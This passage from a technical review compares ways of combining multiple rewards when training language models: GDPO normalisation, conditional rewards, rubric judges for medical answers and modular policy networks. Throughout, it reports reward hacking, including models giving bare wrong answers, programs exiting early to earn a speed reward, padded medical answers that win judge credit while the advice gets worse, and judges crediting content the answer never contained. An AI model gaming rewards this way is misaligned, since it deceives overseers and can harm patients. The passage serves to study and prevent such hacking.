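| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
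| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

Leaving out the division is simpler and also separates the two cases, since totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. But the model trained this way never learned the format, probably because correctness spans six points and format only one, so groups that differ only in format produce small updates.

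In the mathematics experiment, three models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
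| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made answers much shorter, and both lowered accuracy somewhat on AIME. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length but not for accuracy.

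The smallest model's training curves show a partial collapse under GRPO. With both methods, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Under GDPO, correctness recovered and kept rising. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answer in each batch grew sharply. The average length reward stayed nearly perfect, so it hid these few very long answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's imprecise advantages, but GDPO also changes the balance between the reward terms, which could explain the difference.

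For code, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained with two reward terms, the share of tests passed and a length term, and in some runs a third for running without errors. With two terms, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. On Taco, for example, it passed 48.4% against GRPO's 45.1%. With three terms, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. Adding the third term to GDPO cut the share of Taco programs with bugs from 36.2% to 28.0%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%, even though GDPO normalises each term separately.

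### When a smaller weight changes nothing

A designer who cares more about correctness than length would naturally lower the length weight. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers to AIME questions that ran over the limit barely changed. It clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

An invented example shows why. On a hard problem, suppose a long answer is right 20% of the time and a short one 5%. On an easy problem, the figures are 90% and 85%. The length weight is 0.5, and only short answers can earn it. The expected rewards, before any normalisation, are:

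| Problem | Long answer | Short answer, length always rewarded | Short answer, length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.075 |
| Easy | 0.90 | **1.35** | **1.275** |

When the length reward is unconditional, the short answer gets the higher total reward on the hard problem at any length weight above 0.15. When the model gets the length reward only for correct answers, the short answer gets the higher total only on the easy problem, where a shorter answer is only slightly less likely to be correct.

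Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. With the conditional length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% measured before training, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. With the same reward, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so designers could again use the weight to set how much length mattered.

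Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a theoretical model to show how unconditional rewards can favour a shortcut that always earns the easy reward and sometimes earns the hard one by luck. If the shortcut is always short and correct 10% of the time, while careful work is short 10% of the time and correct 91% of the time, the shortcut earns 1.1 on average and careful work earns 1.01. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO then converges to the shortcut, whatever policy it starts from. If only correct answers can earn the brevity reward, careful work still earns 1.01 but the shortcut earns only 0.2.

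The trained models behaved much like this. One learned to answer a remainder problem with only a number, which was wrong, and others wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed. Lower weights only delayed the decline, and normalising each term separately did not prevent it. Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when the rewards were summed, and 58.1% with a conditional brevity reward. With the conditional reward, its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

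Li and colleagues automate the choice of which reward comes first. They train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large shifts. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested.

Verma used a smoother condition to repair the search agent whose reward had risen while its accuracy fell:

reward = F + F × σ(F) × (sum of the other terms)

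F measures the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier F × σ(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

Making other reward terms conditional on a correct answer has drawbacks. If nearly every answer is wrong, those terms provide almost no training signal. A multiplier of zero also cancels penalties, so under this formula the model isn't penalized for malformed tool calls when its answer is wrong. For multi-step tasks, Verma recommends keeping format and safety terms active whatever the outcome. A conditional length reward is also no longer specified separately from the correctness reward, because a mistake in the answer checker corrupts both.

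### What a weight means after normalisation

Dividing each term by its own standard deviation makes its effective weight depend on how much the answers in a group differ. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct. One of the correct ones is badly formatted, and all the others are well formatted. Before the final batch step, GDPO's advantages are:

| Answer | From correctness | From format | Total |
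|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format (7) | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Correct, bad format (1) | 0.97 | −3.75 | **−2.78** |
| Wrong, good format (8) | −0.97 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

Although the weights are equal, GDPO discourages the correct answer with bad format far more strongly than the wrong answers. GRPO would treat them alike because each has a total reward of 1. If half of the answers had bad format, GDPO would penalize a format error as much as a wrong answer. As with the legged robot trained with separate critics, an auditor cannot determine the balance between reward terms from the weights. Under GDPO, that balance also differs between questions and changes as the model improves.

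*Two is better than one* (2026) argues the opposite. When two terms are added at their original scales, the one that varies more dominates, so the designer's weights do not control how much each term contributes. In its experiment with a Qwen2.5 model, normalising the terms separately kept accuracy at its peak, while adding them first made accuracy peak early and then slowly decline. The arithmetic in both arguments is correct. GRPO applies the weights to terms measured in reward points, and GDPO applies them to terms measured in standard deviations. Points make more sense when the terms share a natural scale, and standard deviations when their scales are arbitrary.

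Both methods can magnify very small differences in reward. Under GRPO, totals of 1.00 and 1.01 also become −0.71 and 0.71, so noise produces as strong a signal as a real difference. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that totals can be this close when one term falls as another rises. GDPO avoids that case but can still magnify small differences within a single term, unless a constant added to the denominator limits the effect.

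Verma tried four versions of a separately developed method that also normalises each term, and none beat the conditional reward. Verma argues that equal scaling diluted correctness, the term that should dominate. The evidence is weak because one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts GDPO's last step for correlations between terms, but the adjustment multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between terms.

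### Safety as a veto or a budget

Under both GRPO and GDPO, an unsafe answer can still have a positive advantage if it scores well on the other reward terms. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, where a model talks with simulated dementia patients. A judge model checks each conversation for violations such as unsafe permission or coercion. If it finds one, a fixed negative advantage, −λ, replaces the conversation's other advantages at every turn.

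According to the paper, a violating conversation always ranks below every safe one in its group. That requires λ to be greater than 5, because a safe conversation's advantage is the sum of five terms that can each be as low as −1. The veto penalizes only violations that the judge detects.

Song and colleagues also replace standardised scores with ranks, because many conversational turns leave the patient's state unchanged. If one turn in a group of eight helps and the rest have no effect, standardising gives the seven tied turns −0.35 each. Ranks, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, give them −0.14, which is a smaller but still unearned penalty.

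A veto suits violations that a judge can label yes or no. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) instead limits the average rates of harmful help and needless refusal. Training adjusts a penalty weight for each rate, depending on whether the rate is above or below its limit. An auditor can understand a limit on harmful answers more easily than a weight, but has to follow the penalty weights through training to know what the model was optimising at any step. Limits do not eliminate hacking either. Li and colleagues found that correctness also declined substantially under constrained training.

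### What the total hides

Verma recommends saving a record of every answer during evaluation, and of at least a sample during training. Each record contains the full text, the tool calls, the total reward and the value of each of its terms. It also includes separate measures of correctness, flags for cut-off or unreadable output, and the version numbers of the reward code and the parser. The full text lets a researcher rescore old answers after correcting the reward code.

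The flags are there because the reward function in Verma's software received only text and had to extract the tool calls from it, so a parsing error could look like bad behaviour by the model. The text also shows differences between agents that don't appear in the scores. For example, two search agents can be equally accurate even if one reads what it retrieves and the other answers from memory, but Verma expects only the first to cope with unfamiliar questions.

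Records of behaviour can warn of a collapse earlier than the reward does. In Verma's four unsuccessful runs, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed. Verma's rule of thumb, based on those runs, is to save the model and intervene when the number rises to 1.5 times its usual level.

Verma also advises checking how much each term contributes. Under GDPO, this check requires the standard deviation of every term within each group. An auditor can calculate it from the saved terms only if the log contains every answer in the group. A project that saves only a sample of its training answers should therefore sample whole groups.

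## Checklist rewards for medical answers

A program cannot check whether medical advice is good the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. For open-ended questions like this, developers often train a language model with a rubric, a checklist of natural-language criteria. Another language model, the judge, marks each answer against the rubric to produce a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a model can earn more points on such checklists while its medical answers get worse. The paper proposes ProRubric, a different way of combining the criteria, which prevents part of this decline.

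### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each question has its own rubric. One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria, such as listing urgent warning signs (weight 10), not settling on a single diagnosis (9) and describing whiplash as a common injury (7). The judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks, divided by the total of the positive weights.

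Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights, and the reward cannot go below 0. In the car-accident rubric the weights add up to 233, so listing the warning signs is worth about 4% of the reward. GRPO then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, as it does in mathematics.

A doctor who cannot program can read a rubric's criteria and see from a log of the marks why one answer earned more than another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Dropout* that rubrics make quality "explicit and auditable". But an auditor who relies on the log has to assume that the judge marks correctly and that an answer with more marks is better.

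### More points for worse advice

ProRubric trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured its rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written HealthBench criteria that were held out of training. These criteria assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

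After training, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

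A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria, so the appropriateness scores come from a model, not a doctor. On HealthBench's test of judges, it agreed with physicians at a balanced F1 score of 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. Judges without a rubric also chose the untrained 4B model more often. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

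### Length, judges and training data

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before, which makes length an obvious suspect. The researchers tested this and several other explanations on the 4B model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | **54.1** | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
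| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria × 3 | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | **35.0** | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates didn't help either. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, restored most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning.

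To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers instead of using reinforcement learning. They chose each answer from six samples by taking the one that scored highest on the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so using the rubrics only to select examples did no harm.

The control for the judge is weaker. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that the decline is not specific to one evaluator. But all the training rewards came from a model in a third family, Doubao. Coverage appeared to rise by 17.7 points under a Doubao judge, compared with 5.5 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lenient marking during training may therefore have contributed to the decline, and changing the evaluator afterwards cannot rule this out.

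Grouping the criteria without changing their wording, and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. This recovered about a third of the loss.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can replace points for a hard one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria. The model gets the triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) right with probability 0.2 and meets each of two easier criteria with probability 0.5. The table shows how much expected reward the model gains by raising one of these probabilities by 0.5, assuming that the criteria are independent:

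| Improvement | Weighted sum | All three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, from 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.167 | **0.125** |
| One easier criterion, from 0.5 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.05 |

When the reward sums the three criteria, raising the probability of meeting any one of them by 0.5 adds 0.5/3, or 0.167, to the expected reward. Advice to drink water therefore adds as much as a correct triage decision, and is probably much easier to learn. If the answer must meet all three criteria to earn the reward, the expected reward is the product of their probabilities, which starts at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Improving triage raises it to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, a gain of 0.125, while improving an easier criterion raises it to only 0.1, a gain of 0.05.

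A model that always meets the two easier criteria but never improves its triage gets a reward of 0.73 under the sum, but only 0.2 if every criterion must be met. Requiring every criterion works like the conditional rewards used in mathematics training, except that each criterion counts only if all the others are met.

This rule becomes impractical for long lists. If ten independent criteria each hold half the time, all ten hold in about one answer in a thousand. Nearly every answer in a GRPO group then gets a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Merging each medical rubric into a single group of criteria left about two thirds of the GRPO groups with identical rewards. Appropriateness was about the same as ProRubric's, at 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5.

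### ProRubric's groups and failure clauses

ProRubric therefore divides each rubric into two to five groups. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria, writes a short description of each group and adds up the weights of its criteria. In the car accident example, the groups and their weights are recognising an emergency (59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). The judge gives each group a single mark.

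Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail regardless of what else the answer gets right. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a negative criterion only subtracts points, which the model can earn back by meeting other criteria.

The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100:

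| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | **−5.8** |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher without its most important advice if it named one more item. An auditor can run this comparison on any rubric before training, and it reveals incentives that are hard to see by reading the criteria separately. It also exposes a weakness in ProRubric, which deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice.

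After training, ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, better than the weighted sum on both. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points to 34.5, but ProRubric's own results had a standard deviation of 2.7 between runs, so the clauses' benefit was less clear than in the editing test. All-or-nothing marks may not be necessary either, since partial credit for each group gave 36.3 and a single overall mark for the unchanged checklist gave 36.7. The results support judging criteria together, but they don't show that ProRubric's method is the best way to do so.

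ProRubric also remains far below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness, mainly because it still adds up the groups' scores. In the car-accident rubric, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75% of the reward. Extra material can still raise the scores for those groups, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

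The researchers describe the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the requirements. Yet the model trained on written answers had about the same coverage as ProRubric and much higher appropriateness, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. (That model did lose 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.)

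Grouping also makes the log less detailed. The car-accident log would contain four marks instead of 32, and to find out which requirement had failed, an auditor would need to mark the original checklist separately. The automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the rewritten description preserves the criterion's meaning.

### Judges that give credit for missing content

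In an earlier study published in May, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) attributed reward hacking to judges and incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel, grading the same answers against the same rubrics.

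Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 cases of false credit, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

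*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the second kind of mistake. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one example, a rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

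Judges also have trouble with criteria that require evidence. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) found that rewards had given credit for invented citations in 10% of the HealthBench Pro cases it audited. A judge without a search tool can check that an answer names a study and a sample size, but not that the study exists.

These results mean that an auditor can treat a log of marks only as a record of the judge's opinions. Criteria that the model has recently learned to satisfy are worth checking again, since false credit was increasingly common among them. A simple way to test whether a mark depends on the answer's content is to delete the relevant passage and mark the answer again.

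Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They give the trained model the rubric, sample some answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to detect that peak.

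### What the rubric leaves out

Training the medical model under the stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

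Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward an answer for including particular content accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or that something is absent accounted for only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but there are far too many possible errors and digressions to list.

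This explanation and compensation could both be true. ProRubric showed that the same criteria do less harm when combined differently, but two thirds of the loss remained, and missing criteria could account for some of it. However, adding the missing criteria to a summed score may not be enough. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added two criteria to every medical rubric, requiring that everything in the answer be necessary and correct. After training with these criteria, the model's answers beat the untrained model's in only 4.3% of comparisons, barely more than the 3.1% without them.

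Their own method, FORK, works much better. It splits an answer into sentences and calculates precision, P, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It then combines precision with rubric coverage, C:

reward = 2PC / (P + C)

An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.32, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5. Padding therefore reduces the reward even if it adds no errors.

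| Model | Coverage | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | **35.7** | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| FORK | 32.5 | **53.2** | **68.0%** | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, and the evaluating judge, GPT-5.4, preferred its answers to the untrained model's. ProRubric's two rubric-free judges disagreed about whether it beat the untrained model. The studies used different models and tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

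FORK also records which sentences contributed to which criteria, so an auditor can see which ones earned reward and which were padding. But the judge has to identify the necessary sentences, and its direct judgments of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models.

### Checks in code and hidden evidence

Code can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this wherever possible when training a model that answers questions about images. For example, if an answer should state a certain time, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. About 61% of the criteria in the data for their reward model could be checked this way, and a judge marked the rest.

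The model that extracts the time does not receive the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting one from the trained model's answer. Neither it nor the judge receives the image, because either could use it to work out an answer that the trained model never gave.

To test these precautions, they wrote 1,000 faulty answers, including some that reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer and others designed to fool the reward model. The table shows how often each kind received false credit:

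| Setup | No final answer | Designed to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | **11.5%** | **18.0%** |
| Without checks in code | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| With images visible | 14.1% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in every setup, so an auditor who tested the reward only on those answers would have missed the difference between the setups. That difference matters because training can reinforce any error that earns reward.

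Yu and colleagues deal with compensation by labelling some criteria as essential. If an answer fails one of these, or only partly meets two, its total reward is zero. In the car accident case, ProRubric still gives 75% of the reward to an answer that misses the emergency. This rule would reduce that to zero if someone had labelled the right criterion as essential.

The full method raised the average score on 15 visual benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2, compared with 77.4 for training on final answers alone. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule for essential criteria, and many of the benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check. In medicine, code could check whether an answer gives the correct dose, but not whether it conveys enough urgency. When code can check a criterion, an auditor can rerun the check and get the same result every time.

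### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues use only some of the criteria at each training step, leaving the criteria themselves and the judge unchanged. They reason that a fixed rubric lets the model learn tricks that always earn reward, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized". If that criterion is sometimes missing, the trick earns reward less reliably. The judge scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

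Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked their answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine, with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 7.0 points in science, with the 8-billion-parameter model. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most.

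The evidence for dropout is modest because nearly every result comes from a single training run. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's peak score was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), so a team that regularly checked scores with the stronger judge could have stopped training at the peak and got much the same benefit. The training judge also remained unreliable with dropout. At step 600, it gave credit for 37.9% of the medical criteria when the stronger judge did not, compared with 41.5% without dropout.

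To audit a run with dropout, a reviewer needs to know which criteria counted at each step. Yang and colleagues choose the criteria with a random seed calculated from the question's identifier and the step number, so a reviewer with the code can reconstruct which ones were used.

### What a criterion's weight hides

Dropout works less well when several criteria cover nearly the same thing. One medical question asks only at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Three of the 16 criteria in its rubric are about the injury becoming rare in older children, and one of these requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8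 points.

This rubric rewards mentioning the upper age limit under more than one criterion, so the weights of those criteria need to be added together. An auditor who reads the weights one at a time would underestimate the total reward.

The judge can also make equally weighted criteria count unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give continuous scores instead of yes-or-no marks. Suppose a judge gives an average of 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that do not, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a vaguer criterion. Meeting the first raises the score by 0.8 and meeting the second by 0.2, so the first counts four times as much even if their weights are equal.

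Rescaling the scores to make these gaps equal made the rankings worse. In one test, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. GDPO has a similar problem when it normalises a reward term that barely varies. Fan and colleagues got better results when they limited how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers. To measure the gaps, an auditor needs answers with reliable labels for every criterion, which a log of the judge's scores does not provide.

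## Training a policy network to have separable parts

A policy network can lack parts that match its reward terms and observation channels, even when designers have named them all. An auditor who wanted to delete only the part of the coffee robot's network that prevents spills would probably not find one. Researchers have two approaches to training networks that have such parts. In the first, they encourage the network to form modules, or groups of neurons that work largely on their own, and then search for them. In the second, they decide in advance which part of the network will learn from which experience.

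### Why ordinary training mixes functions

A policy-gradient update uses a single number, the advantage, to adjust every weight that influenced the action. If the coffee robot slows down before a door and earns a high total reward, the update strengthens the same weights whether the reward came from the speed term or the spill term.

Sharing also saves neurons, because both terms depend on how quickly the robot can stop and the network can compute this once instead of separately for each term.

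The third reason is that very different networks can behave identically. Suppose one neuron carries the desired speed s, another carries the spill risk v, and the next layer computes the motor command 2s − 3v. In a second network, the neurons carry p = s + v and q = s − v, and the next layer computes −0.5p + 2.5q, which also equals 2s − 3v. Deleting v from the first network removes only its response to spill risk, while deleting p or q from the second changes its response to both speed and spill risk. The two networks earn the same return, so the reward does not steer training toward the first. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) notes that gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular.

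The second network still contains s and v, but only as combinations of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with no computation in common and scored how selectively they could disable each one, with 0 meaning not at all. In networks whose neurons apply the tanh function, deleting individual neurons scored 0.00, but deleting combinations of neurons scored up to 0.47. In networks that use softplus instead, deleting individual neurons already scored 0.59. An auditor who examined only single neurons would have missed the divisions in the tanh networks. But the search needs labelled examples of both computations, so it can only find a division that someone already suspects.

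### A penalty on long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, borrow an idea from the brain, where long connections cost space and energy. They place each neuron at a point on a plane, with the layers one unit apart and the neurons of each layer spread along a row of length 1. Training then adds a cost for every weight w between two neurons at distance d:

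cost = λ × log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a weight of 1 and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.05 for a connection straight up to the next layer and 0.38 for one that crosses the whole row. Because of the logarithm, one large weight adds a smaller penalty than two weights half its size, which pushes the network towards a few strong connections. During training, the method also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the penalty, so important connections can become short instead of disappearing.

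Soligo and colleagues used PPO to train small policies, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, on three gridworld tasks. In Go to Key, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys. In Dynamic Obstacles, it must reach a goal without hitting three moving obstacles. The third task adds another dimension to Dynamic Obstacles. The agent observes each object's coordinates relative to itself and earns 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. After most of the training, the researchers deleted the weakest connections and trained the remaining ones without the penalty.

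### How the algorithm finds modules

The researchers adapted the Louvain algorithm to find the modules automatically. This algorithm divides a network into groups whose internal connections are stronger than expected by chance. The standard version works poorly on neural networks for two reasons. One input often connects to many neurons, which makes the first layer look like its own group, and the algorithm tends to split modules that span several layers.

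The adapted version sets the inputs aside, groups the other neurons, and then adds each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It goes on merging neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first is isolation:

isolation = internal weight / (internal weight + weight crossing the boundary)

Isolation is the share of a module's weight that stays inside it, so a module with 9 units of weight inside and 1 unit crossing its boundary scores 0.9. The second score, agreement, measures how well the modules match a separate grouping of neurons that are active at the same time. Across the three tasks, average isolation rose from 0.78 under a weak penalty to 0.95 under a strong one, and agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.83.

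Strong penalties may be unavoidable. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network with moderately modular wiring can have almost no division of labour, and that only very sparse links between the parts ensured that the parts specialised.

### One module for each direction

The modules divided the work by direction of movement. To test this, Soligo and colleagues replaced every parameter in a module with −50, which effectively disables it, and ran 10,000 episodes. These are the results for one agent on the three-dimensional task:

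| Module disabled | Forward or back | Left or right | Up or down | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 43% | 21% | 77% |
| First | **6%** | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| Second | 71% | **6%** | 23% | 45% |
| Third | 71% | 23% | **6%** | 53% |

A second test reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In Go to Key, the ratio of successful to failed vertical moves was 37 to 1 for the intact agent and 9 to 1 with the vertical module disabled. With that module's signs reversed, the ratio fell to 1 to 103 because the agent moved the wrong way.

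These tests are less informative than they look. Each module includes the connections to its own action outputs, so a value of −50 would suppress those actions even if another part of the network decided when to take them. The wiring is better evidence in networks this small, since a module that receives no connections from the others cannot depend on them. Soligo and colleagues also conclude that the remaining modules still made good decisions, because the share of moves ending in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. But an agent that can't move in one direction often wanders without reaching its goal, which adds many harmless moves to the total, and the share of unsuccessful episodes rose from 23% to at least 47%.

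Modularity also reduced the return. At the penalty where modules first appeared, the return was 11.4% lower in Dynamic Obstacles, 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional version and 0.8% lower in Go to Key. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters.

The modules matched a division in the observations and actions, since horizontal coordinates went with horizontal moves. The reward had only one term, so it had no division for them to match. In the obstacle tasks, a designer would probably have separated reaching the goal from avoiding obstacles, but each module handled both for its own direction. As the penalty grew, the modules became more isolated and the networks relied less on the obstacles' positions, until the networks with the most isolated modules used only the goal's position and ignored the obstacles.

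The sparse wiring also revealed a shortcut. In Pong, where the paddle moves only up and down, the penalty produced a single module, and one network won every game 21–0 with 37 parameters. Its diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's paddle, so it relied on the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found in a decision tree.

### Choosing where a network learns

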